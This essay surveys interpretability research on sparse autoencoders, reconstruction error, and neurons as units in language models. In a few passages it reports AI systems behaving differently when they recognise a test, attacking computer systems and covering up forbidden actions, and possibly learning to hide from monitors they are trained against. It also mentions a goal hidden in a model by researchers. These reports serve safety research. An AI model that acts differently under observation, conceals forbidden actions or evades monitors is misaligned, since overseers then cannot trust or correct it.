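Blocks are also flat, so they help only with curved features that fit into a few dimensions. The artificial surfaces in the Geometric Wall study have as few as 4 dimensions but bend through a space of 128, so a small block couldn't contain them. Michaud and colleagues raise the possibility that real features also ripple through many dimensions. Zaher and colleagues propose units that follow the surface. Each unit is a local map of one region, and sparsity is defined relative to the directions available there. If blocks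 or curved units greatly reduced the unexplained error in a language model for the same number of bits, that would be strong evidence that geometry causes much of the apparent floor. If they didn't, noise would become a more plausible explanation.

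## How much of the model's behaviour depends on the unexplained part?

Much of the model's behaviour depends on the unexplained part, at least for the dictionaries tested so far. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from their dictionary of 16 million latents, the model's predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. This doesn't show which abilities suffered, or whether the missing part consists of features that a larger dictionary would find.

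### Swapping in the reconstruction

In the standard test, researchers run the model on ordinary text up to the layer that the SAE reconstructs. They replace the activation x at every token with its reconstruction x̂, run the remaining layers as usual, and compare the predictions with the original ones.

Researchers usually compare the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If p falls from 0.5 to 0.4 for one token, the loss for that token rises from 0.69 to 0.92.

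Loss can miss some of the damage a reconstruction does to the model's predictions. Suppose the original model gives the correct token a probability of 50%, a second token 40% and a third 10%, and the reconstruction swaps the last two probabilities. The loss on this token doesn't change, because the correct token still has a probability of 50%, but the KL divergence is 0.42 instead of zero.

Gao and colleagues found that, among SAEs with the same number of active latents, the rise in loss and the KL divergence each closely followed a power law in the reconstruction error as the dictionary grew. So for one model and one training recipe, a lower FVU means less damage to the predictions. The relationship no longer held when they changed the number of active latents after training. It also depended on the type of SAE, since TopK SAEs in GPT-2 small did less damage than other types with the same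 error.

If the error has a floor, this relationship implies that the damage has one too. With 32 active latents, the fitted curve for GPT-4 gives an FVU of 0.30 for 16 million latents and 0.20 for an unlimited dictionary. Going from 16 million latents to an unlimited dictionary would therefore leave two-thirds of the damage if damage were proportional to FVU, or 44% if it grew as the square of FVU.

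### 98.2% or 10%?

The same GPT-4 dictionary also has a score of 98.2%, which sounds like near-perfect success. The score compares the SAE with the crudest possible intervention, setting the whole layer to zero:

score = 1 − (loss with SAE − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Setting the residual stream to zero erases everything the model has computed up to that layer, which makes the loss, and therefore the score's denominator, very large. Almost any reconstruction then gets a high score. Gao and colleagues included the 98.2% figure only for completeness, and preferred to ask how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss.

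One dictionary can get both results, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally and 13.0 with the layer set to zero. Suppose also that, near this model's size, training with a tenth of the compute raises the loss by 0.2.

| Loss with the SAE | Score against a zeroed layer | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.1 | 99.1% | 32% |
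| 2.2 | 98.2% | 10% |
| 2.4 | 96.4% | 1% |
| 2.6 | 94.5% | 0.1% |

The first score hardly changes, while the second falls by a factor of a thousand. A reader could easily see only minor differences in a table of scores between 94% and 99%.

The compute scale makes more sense for a strong model because loss gets harder to reduce as models improve. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. Most of the early gains come from learning common patterns such as grammar and frequent phrases, so an SAE that captures only those patterns could still keep the loss fairly low.

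However, the compute scale requires a curve of loss against compute for the model, which researchers outside the company that trained it often can't get. KL divergence doesn't require this curve, but the same KL divergence may mean that far more of the internal structure is missing in GPT-4 than in GPT-2, because a small part of GPT-4's machinery might be enough to predict most common tokens. An SAE can also be useful for a particular task even if inserting it makes the model much worse. And it's easy to get a perfect score without explaining anything, since using the activation's own coordinates as the latents reconstructs it exactly. Any measure of damage therefore has to be used together with a measure of how well people can understand the latents.

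In the quantization model, the number of skills a model learns is proportional to its number of parameters. If parameters grow as the square root of compute, a model with a tenth of GPT-4's compute would have about a third of its parameters, and so about a third of its skills. By that reasoning, the substituted model would perform as if it had lost about two-thirds of GPT-4's skills. This is only an analogy, because the SAE may slightly degrade many skills instead of removing the rarest ones.

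The 10% figure is also for one SAE at one layer. Following a computation through the model requires reconstructions at many layers. In the invented example, ten SAEs that each raised the loss by 0.2 would raise it by 2.0 if the increases added up. They might not add up, because several SAEs could be missing the same information.

### When the FVU improves and the predictions don't

FVU can be particularly misleading when researchers compare models of different sizes. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a research log on SAEs in the middle layers of language models, reports that at fixed sparsity, explained variance was higher in larger models, but the SAEs preserved the models' behaviour less well. It attributes this to the variance of the activations growing with model size.

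Suppose a small model's activations have a variance of 100 and the SAE's average squared error is 10, so the FVU is 0.10. If a larger model has a variance of 1,000 and an error of 50, its FVU is only 0.05, although the error is five times as large. The extra variance may lie mostly in a few directions that are easy to reconstruct, as it does with massive activations. In that case, the larger error could affect the model's behaviour more than the lower FVU suggests, whereas it would be harmless if everything in the model had grown in proportion.

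The log is a small study, and its author says it is neither a fitted scaling law nor evidence of a hard limit on interpretability. It still bears on whether larger models need larger dictionaries. In the Qwen3 comparison, the largest model already had the highest FVU. If growing variance made that FVU misleadingly low, the gap in preserved behaviour would be wider than the FVUs suggest. Repeating the comparison with loss after substitution would show whether it is.

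### Are SAE errors worse than random errors?

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that SAE errors in GPT-2 small change the model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. The test compared each SAE reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from the true activation. In the residual stream, the reconstruction changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence. This looked like a defect in the method, since it meant SAEs were making systematic mistakes where the model was sensitive to them.

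However, a random point may be too weak a comparison, because a random error spreads evenly over all 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream. If the later layers depended mainly on 100 of those dimensions, only 13% of the random error's squared length would fall within them, while an error made of real features could fall within them almost entirely.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024) therefore reran the test with more realistic random errors in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They made each error by subtracting one activation from another and scaling the result to the same length as the SAE's error. The two activations either came from other tokens or were artificial ones with the same average and correlations as real activations. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two of them is also a combination of features, some with negative strengths.

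They also corrected a flaw in an earlier baseline, which had moved the activation towards a randomly chosen one. That move subtracts part of the original activation, and so removes some of the information the model was using. It did more damage than moving along the difference between two unrelated activations, and would have made the SAE's errors look too harmless by comparison.

Most of the gap disappeared with the new baselines. In layer 6, SAEs at all the sparsity levels tested changed the predictions about as much as the realistic random errors did. The match varied considerably between layers. Lee and Heimersheim also compared averages, which could hide a minority of tokens where the SAE does much worse.

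The reply convincingly explains why SAE errors looked unusually harmful, but they are still harmful. An SAE's error is about as damaging as a random mixture of the model's own activity, and much more damaging than featureless noise of the same size. This is evidence against the hope that the unexplained part is mostly noise that doesn't affect the later layers. It also fits the finding by Engels and colleagues that both the linear and nonlinear error affect the model's behaviour.

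End-to-end SAEs are trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations, which makes their errors matter less. Lee and Heimersheim stretched these errors and found that they had little effect on the predictions up to a length of about 50, after which the effect rose steeply. For comparison, two typical activations in the layer they studied are about 82 apart. These SAEs have large reconstruction errors but do little damage, so a model can evidently lose a lot of the variance in its activations without much harm if the loss is in the right directions.

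The latents of end-to-end SAEs don't seem to be better than those of ordinary SAEs, since perturbing the model along them didn't affect its predictions more. An end-to-end SAE may also get the right prediction by making the later layers compute it in a different way than they normally would, which would defeat the purpose of using the SAE to explain the model. A variant that also has to match the activations in later layers is meant to prevent this.

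*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved an activation step by step towards a target and recorded the step at which the model's output changed fastest. On average, this was step 41 for targets that the model had produced itself, about 41 for SAE reconstructions of those targets, and 52 for random targets. On this measure, the later layers respond to a reconstruction much as they do to an ordinary activation. However, the test doesn't show whether a reconstruction keeps the specific information in the original. A reconstruction that dropped the name of a coffee shop and kept everything else could easily pass.

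Another weakness of all substitution tests is that later layers sometimes compensate when a researcher damages an earlier one, which interpretability researchers call self-repair. A small rise in loss could therefore mean either that the missing part didn't matter or that later layers made up for its absence.

### Error nodes

In March 2025, Anthropic introduced circuit tracing, a method for tracing how a model arrives at a particular answer. It represents the unexplained part as error nodes.

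The method replaces the model's MLP layers with a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from its input. Researchers then draw a graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents and the possible next tokens, and each edge shows how much one node contributes to another.

The transcoder's output never quite matches the real MLP's, so for every layer and token the graph includes an error node equal to the difference. With these nodes, the graph reproduces the model's output exactly. An error node has outgoing edges, because the missing activity affects later nodes, but no incoming edges, because nobody knows what produced that activity. A path traced backwards therefore ends when it reaches an error node.

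Small errors compound over a long path. Suppose 80% of the influence on each node comes from latents and tokens, and 20% from error nodes. If a computation has three such steps between the prompt and the answer, only 0.8³, or about 51%, of the influence on the answer can be traced back to the prompt.

| Share from error nodes at each step | Traced to the prompt over 3 steps | Traced to the prompt over 6 steps |
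|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51% | 26% |
| 10% | 73% | 53% |
| 5% | 86% | 74% |

These shares are invented, and real graphs have paths of many different lengths. In this example, halving the error at each step doubles the explained share over six steps, so a modest improvement in the dictionary can matter more for tracing than for a single reconstruction. If better models use longer chains of internal steps, the dictionary has to improve just to explain the same share of the computation.

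A graph can be useful even if error nodes carry much of the influence. If it contains a path through latents for "Texas" and "capital", and suppressing those latents changes the answer as expected, researchers have evidence that the model uses them to produce the answer. They can't conclude that no other mechanism contributed, because an error node could contain one. Similarly, when researchers search a dictionary, finding a latent for deception is evidence that the model represents deception, but failing to find one is weak evidence that it doesn't.

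### Looking for harmful intent

A more practical test is whether a dictionary helps with a useful task. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported such a test, on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They were particularly interested in prompts unlike the training examples, because people who want to misuse a model will keep finding new ways to ask.

The usual way to detect harmful prompts is with a linear probe. Researchers collect activations from harmful and harmless prompts and fit a direction w so that the dot product w·x is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. An SAE probe is fitted in the same way, but it uses the strengths of the SAE's latents, usually only a few of them. The team expected the SAE probe to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful concepts is less able to pick up accidental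 patterns in the training examples.

The SAE probes did worse than the plain probes, which worked very well and took little compute. Kantamneni and Engels (2025) tested a wider range of conditions, including scarce data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels, and similarly found that SAE probes didn't consistently beat simple methods. Simple methods without SAEs also did about as well on some related tasks where SAEs had looked promising, such as finding spurious correlations and low-quality datasets.

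One explanation is that the dictionary is missing the concept. Since x = x̂ + e, a plain probe's score splits exactly into two parts:

w·x = w·x̂ + w·e

If harmful prompts raise w·x by 3 on average but raise w·x̂ by only 1, two-thirds of the evidence is in the reconstruction error, where an SAE probe can't use it. If almost all of the evidence is in x̂, the dictionary captures the information, but splitting or absorption may have spread it over so many latents that a few aren't enough. The two cases need different remedies, because a larger dictionary might help with missing concepts but could make absorption worse.

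Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment doesn't test how complete the dictionary is. Even if an SAE decomposed every activation perfectly into understandable latents, a probe on a few of them might not generalise better than a plain probe. In Marks's view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts, and there was never a strong reason to expect that. Marks thought it would be fairer to let people use their understanding of the latents, for example by removing those that are obviously irrelevant to the task.

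A member of the DeepMind team replied that slightly worse performance from SAE probes wouldn't have caused much concern, but that the size of the gap suggested a failure to find the right concepts. Either harmful intent isn't one of the model's own concepts or the SAEs were poor. The team member added that this experiment alone hadn't changed the team's mind. Several other applications had failed, including attempts to make models forget specific knowledge, and problems such as absorption and missing features had accumulated.

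Marks seems right that the probe results alone can't show how much is missing, because a human label such as "harmful intent" may not match any single concept in the model. In that case, even a perfect dictionary would have no single latent for it. But the results do undermine one reason for caring about the FVU. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the work in Kantamneni and Engels's paper, warns that although newer SAEs have improved reconstruction loss, it may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

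### DeepMind and Anthropic change course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reduced its work on SAEs after these results, and in December 2025 it gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's new approach, which is to choose a problem that matters for safety, find a task on today's models that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first.

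The unexplained part was one of the reasons. The team writes that dictionary learning has a significant approximation error that "shows no signs of going away". Every scaling curve shows the error shrinking, so this is a bit too strong if it means that the error doesn't shrink, but it is fair if it means that nobody can see the error approaching zero. In a footnote, the team adds that larger SAEs capture concepts that were previously in the error, which suggests that the error isn't just interference between features in superposition.

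DeepMind's researchers also doubt that reducing the error is a useful goal in itself. They spent much of 2024 designing SAEs that reconstructed activations better at the same sparsity, and afterwards found it hard to say what they had learned. Eliminating the error would be ideal but seems unrealistic, and nobody knows how much error is acceptable for a given purpose. They now suspect that networks have some clear structure that drives the main aspects of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Most successes so far have come from the clear structure.

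The main example is a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had stopped misbehaving in the company's alignment tests, apparently because it had become better at recognising when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs didn't provide a better one despite years of work on them.

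The team still considers SAEs good for discovering things that nobody thought to look for. Researchers have used incomplete dictionaries to find that models represent whether they recognise a person or place, and to uncover a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model.

Anthropic, which had done the most to scale up dictionaries, announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Its interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, but now focuses on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

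Most of the stated reasons concern urgency. Models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why. Another reason is that the original goal, a complete account of a model's mechanisms, has proven hard to reach. Meanwhile, methods that translate internal activity into text are making progress and already support some of Anthropic's monitoring, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

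Both teams judged full decomposition too slow or too uncertain compared with the alternatives, but neither has shown that it is impossible. Their judgement depends heavily on how soon they expect dangerous AI systems. Someone who expected to have thirty years before then could accept the same evidence and keep working on dictionaries.

### The case for continuing

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by an OpenAI researcher published in the same month as DeepMind's announcement, is the best-known defence of the older goal of understanding networks completely. It gives two reasons. First, when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is pretending to be, only the mechanism can distinguish them. Second, people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working, which matters because future systems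 may be very different from today's.

The essay argues that progress can be measured, and proposes a much stricter version of the substitution test. Researchers would write an explanation of when each feature is active, predict the activations from the explanations alone, and put those predictions into the model. In the ordinary test, the SAE's encoder computes the exact strength of every latent, so the SAE can do well even if nobody understands what its latents mean. The stricter test would also count gaps in human understanding as error.

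By the strictest measures, all existing methods score zero. The author therefore suggests using weaker measures for now and strengthening them over time, and expects researchers to make progress by fully explaining small models first. An explanation of a model as simple as GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, could show how to explain GPT-2. The author's group trains models with very few connections, in which circuits of a handful of neurons and attention channels can explain simple behaviours. An earlier circuit for a similarly complex behaviour in an ordinary model used more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total.

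In a discussion below the essay, one critic argued that full understanding is unattainable because a model contains too much detail about the world for anyone to hold in mind. Looking up the relevant details for each question wouldn't be enough, the critic said, because being certain of an answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it, which means accounting for the rest of the model. The critic asked what would still be "ambitious" about the programme if the goal were only more reliable answers.

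Another commenter replied that more reliable answers could be very valuable. If developers train a model to satisfy a monitor they don't understand, the model may learn to hide whatever the monitor detects. Knowing the mechanism would let them correct the cause of the problem, and might make the monitor harder to fool. The dictionary can leave something unexplained and still serve that purpose, as long as the unexplained part is too small to contain a dangerous mechanism. Neither the FVU nor the loss after substitution directly measures whether it is, because a mechanism active on one prompt in a million would hardly affect either average.

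## Does the picture change if neurons are the units?

The picture changes in two ways. First, a model's designers choose how many neurons it has, so the number is known, and in ordinary models it grows more slowly than the number of parameters. Second, neurons reproduce a layer's output exactly, so there is no reconstruction error. The unexplained part is instead what people's descriptions of the neurons miss, and people disagree about how good those descriptions are.

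### What a neuron does

Neurons are the hidden units of a layer's MLP. In older models such as GPT-2, a neuron computes its strength by taking the dot product of the MLP's input with one vector and applying a function much like ReLU. It then adds a second vector, multiplied by that strength, to the residual stream.

Most recent models use gated neurons. Each one computes two dot products, g and u, and its strength is SiLU(g) × u. SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is large and negative. If g = 3 and u = 2, the strength is 2.86 × 2, or about 5.7. If u = −2, the strength is about −5.7, and the neuron pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction. Researchers often treat the two signs, called poles, as separate units, which doubles the number of units.

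### Why researchers turned to dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues concluded in 2023 that neurons are not natural units for human understanding. When they rated how interpretable the neurons in their one-layer model were on a scale from 0 to 14, the median neuron scored 0. That year, OpenAI researchers using an automated method found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by their most generous measure.

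In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) list the main objections to using neurons as units. Many neurons are polysemantic, firing on several unrelated inputs. The way a model represents a concept seems to change between layers, and recalling a fact seems to involve many neurons at once. Superposition offered an explanation for polysemantic neurons, and dictionaries were supposed to undo the superposition.

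### Was superposition misread?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the original evidence. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. One well-known neuron in that network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both.

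In another famous example, a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. Cammarata, who helped find this circuit, had assumed that later neurons would recover the car feature from that combination, but none do. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit like it.

Cammarata attributes InceptionV1's hard-to-interpret late layers to its architecture. Researchers had found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the last layer, but with later improvements to the design, and the same size and training data, 99–100% were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly interpretable. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had neurons for many kinds of car.

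That resembles feature splitting in dictionaries, except that here the model itself makes the finer distinctions. If language models behave the same way, adding neurons gives a model more specific concepts, and the model does not have many more features than neurons.

The main result for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the model's poles do a single main job, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. Roughly 7% do two related jobs, and the other 2–4% remain unexplained. Qwen3-32B has about 3.3 million poles, so covering these jobs would take roughly 3.4 million descriptions, and 65,000 to 130,000 poles would remain unexplained.

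The percentages depend on how the auditor judges a neuron. Cammarata gives most weight to strong firings and doesn't apply one cut-off to every neuron. One neuron fires strongly on the Titanic and weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, which could count as one job or several. Some of its other firings seemed unrelated but turned out to predict "boat" as the next word. The tool had missed this because it used only earlier text. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

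The rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison, because the models, the tools and the standard for "one job" all changed, and splitting neurons by sign makes each unit simpler. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against treating the score as precise.

Even if every neuron represented a single feature, the residual stream would still have superposition. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million neurons writing to a stream of 12,288 dimensions, so their output vectors have to overlap. Cammarata's argument is about whether neurons mix unrelated things.

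### Small circuits made of neurons

Other researchers had already found that neurons work well for tracing specific behaviours. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". They scored every neuron's effect on the choice between the two verb forms, kept the highest-scoring neurons, and set the others to their average strength. Keeping about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons was enough to preserve its preference almost perfectly.

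Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output, where each neuron's contribution is spread over thousands of numbers. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better scoring method closed the remaining gap to SAE latents.

The researchers also traced how the model gets from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small groups of neurons handled steps such as finding the state, and changing their strengths changed the answer. But these tasks are simple, and finding a small circuit for each gives little evidence of how many neurons matter across everything the model does.

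Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. They used the J-lens, an Anthropic method that reads out the concepts in a model's intermediate layers by averaging how small changes there affect what follows. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributes "John" both for prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel, though these inputs have little in common.

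In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This is a weaker result than showing that each neuron represents only one concept, because a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts on different prompts. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact.

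### How fast the number of neurons grows

A standard dense transformer of width d has 4d neurons in each layer. Each layer also has about 12d² parameters: 8d² in the MLP and 4d² in attention. With L layers, the totals are

neurons = 4dL

parameters ≈ 12d²L

If depth grows in proportion to width d, the number of neurons grows as d² and the number of parameters as d³. The number of neurons then grows as the two-thirds power of the number of parameters, so a model with eight times as many parameters has only four times as many neurons.

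| | GPT-2 small | GPT-3 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 96 | 8 times |
| Neurons per layer | 3,072 | 49,152 | 16 times |
| Neurons | 36,864 | 4.7 million | 128 times |
| Parameters | 124 million | 175 billion | About 1,400 times |
| Possible pairs of neurons | 680 million | 11 trillion | About 16,400 times |

The two-thirds rule predicts a 126-fold increase in neurons, very close to the actual increase. The match is partly luck, because depth grew less than width from GPT-2 small to GPT-3, and the vocabulary table holds a large part of GPT-2 small's parameters. The number of neurons grows as the square root of the number of parameters if only width increases, and in proportion to it if only depth increases.

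The last row of the table is less encouraging. Understanding a model may require knowing how its neurons interact, and the number of possible pairs of neurons grows faster than the number of parameters. Most pairs probably don't matter, but researchers would still need to find the ones that do.

How many more neurons a model needs to reach a lower loss depends on how fast loss falls with model size. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.35, halving the gap between the loss and its minimum takes about 7 times as many parameters and 3.7 times as many neurons. With the Pythia exponent of 0.083, it takes about 4,200 times as many parameters and 260 times as many neurons.

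Neuron count scales differently in mixture-of-experts models, which replace each MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and use a router to pick a few of them for each token. If designers add experts without changing the width or depth, the number of neurons grows in proportion to the number of expert parameters. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has about 5.2 million neurons, more than GPT-3, with a fifth of the parameters. It uses only about 184,000 of those neurons on any one token.

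Using a mixture of experts may make individual neurons easier to understand. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that wide networks with few active neurons are more likely to capture interpretable factors, and uses experts as a computationally efficient way to build one. Adding experts increases the total number of neurons, but not necessarily the number needed to explain a single token.

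### How many neurons does one token need?

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports a test of how many neurons matter at a time in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On each token, the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's selected experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

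Whether a 2.9% rise in loss is small depends on the scale used to judge it. If the loss were 2.0, it would rise by 0.058. In the invented example from the discussion of GPT-4, a rise of 0.2 cancels out 90% of the training compute, so a rise of 0.058 would cancel out about half.

An independent group, inneratom-ai (2026), tested whether the result holds for other models by measuring how many neurons 23 open models need per token to stay within the same 2.9% limit (*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*). In all four dense families, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold.

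The last column below gives growth exponents, calculated from the results and the models' nominal sizes. An exponent of 1 would mean the number of neurons needed grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase | Growth exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times | 0.57 |
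| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times | 0.43 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times | 0.24 |

All four exponents are well below 1, so by this measure the size of a token's explanation grows more slowly than the size of the model. This result is clearer than any from the SAE comparisons between models. The exponents may be slightly too high, because larger models have lower loss, so a 2.9% rise in loss is a smaller absolute change for them and the test is stricter.

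But the explanations are very long. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 4,600 neurons per layer on each token, whereas the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for the same family use at most about 150 latents. Across all layers, that makes 286,000 neurons, too many for anyone to read through, so researchers would still have to pick out the few hundred that matter for a particular question, as Arora and colleagues did.

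The group also questions how much the Goodfire result depends on the choice of model and on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left alone a shared expert that processes every token. If its neurons are included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed to stay within the limit to 12%.

### Where does the unexplained part go?

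The contributions of all the neurons in an MLP add up to its output, so keeping every neuron gives zero reconstruction error. Dropping the weak ones introduces error. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the strongest neurons in Gemma 3 4B and got an FVU above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average output.

This can happen if many weak neurons together cancel part of what the strong ones contribute. Suppose the strong neurons add 10 along some direction and the weak ones subtract 8. The true output is 2, but the pruned output is 10. Multiplying the pruned output by 0.2 would fix this case. Shabalin and Piotrowski similarly trained one linear map to correct the pruned output.

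With that correction, the pruned neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, as measured by KL divergence, but still had a much higher FVU. The researchers conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't affect the model's behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the correction was trained on both KL divergence and FVU, while transcoders are normally trained only to reconstruct.

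Weak firings are also harder to explain. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well a judge could tell the texts that activate one unit from those that activate another. Neurons did about as well as transcoder latents when the texts came from their strongest firings, but noticeably worse when the texts came from the whole range of strengths.

Tigges and colleagues directly measured the gap between neurons and their descriptions. They had AI agents experiment on each neuron and describe it, then gave the description to a separate model, which could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison because most of it has nothing to do with any particular neuron.

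In a harder test, the model predicted how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. The researchers switched the neuron off, substituted the predicted strengths, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. Where the neuron fired strongly, the predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The remaining 27% is much like an SAE's reconstruction error, except that it measures gaps in human-readable descriptions. Replacing thousands of neurons with their descriptions at once would show how these errors add up.

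Neurons can also miss concepts that exist only in combinations of words. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases from web text. The best transcoder latent fired most strongly on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron in almost none. Yet the neurons scored 0.988 on a classification test where 1 is perfect, so a high score on this test doesn't show that a neuron represents the phrase. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, neurons matched the phrase in 20.1% of cases.

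This is the best evidence against treating the number of neurons as the number of features. If a model with 5 million neurons had a billion concepts, it would have 200 per neuron, so most concepts would have to be combinations. *Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata also considers it an open question how important combinations are.

Other researchers think neurons are too coarse for a different reason. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split each neuron's weights into several "vocabulary channels", directions that each promote a coherent set of words. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2026) requires a basic unit to describe internal activity accurately and to stay clear across different texts. In its tests, neither neurons nor learned features fully meet both requirements.

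Using neurons as the units leaves out attention, which has about a third of the parameters in each layer of a standard transformer. Arora and colleagues held the attention patterns fixed when they scored neurons, so their circuits can show what information moved between tokens and was then used, but not why the model attended to those tokens.

### Do dictionaries rediscover the neurons?

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared the latents of 13 public transcoders with the neurons of the underlying models. They call a latent a neuron feature if its input and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 6–37% of the dictionary but 58–83% of all latent activity, with the higher shares in the larger models. Neuron features were rare in early layers.

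The researchers then trained transcoders of different sizes on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, running each size twice with different random seeds, and counted the latents that had a close match in the other run.

| Latents | Latents that reappear with another seed | Of these, neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
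| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

The dictionary grew about 32-fold, but the number of reproducible latents only slightly more than doubled. It levelled off close to the layer's 20,480 poles, two for each of its 10,240 neurons. This suggests that most latents in a very large transcoder reflect the training run rather than a fixed part of the model.

The drop in neuron features at the largest size could mean that this transcoder needed more training. Too little training might also keep a real but rare feature from reappearing. The result is also about MLPs, whereas SAEs on the residual stream have to describe the outputs of many layers and of attention, so the number of neurons in one layer isn't a natural limit on their number of features.

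### What the critics say

*Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata's essay has not convinced everyone. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but doesn't think it greatly changes the field's overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings is understood, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Cammarata acknowledges that some people have taken the claims too far.

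Goodfire's later measurements address part of the complaint about hunches, but they don't contradict Hilton, because a person can know what each part of a machine does without knowing how the parts produce a particular result.

A more specific objection concerns the texts used to test neuron descriptions. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that interpretability is most useful when a model does something unexpected. It suggests testing the descriptions on jailbreaks, nonsense text, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. A description based on ordinary text could be accurate on 99.9% of tokens but fail on the ones a safety researcher cares about.

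The router may also partly explain the results from mixture-of-experts models. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that neurons look unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sends them. Sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the separation between concepts may therefore come from the router, and if so, an explanation has to cover the router too. The group has not yet checked this in the model that Goodfire used.

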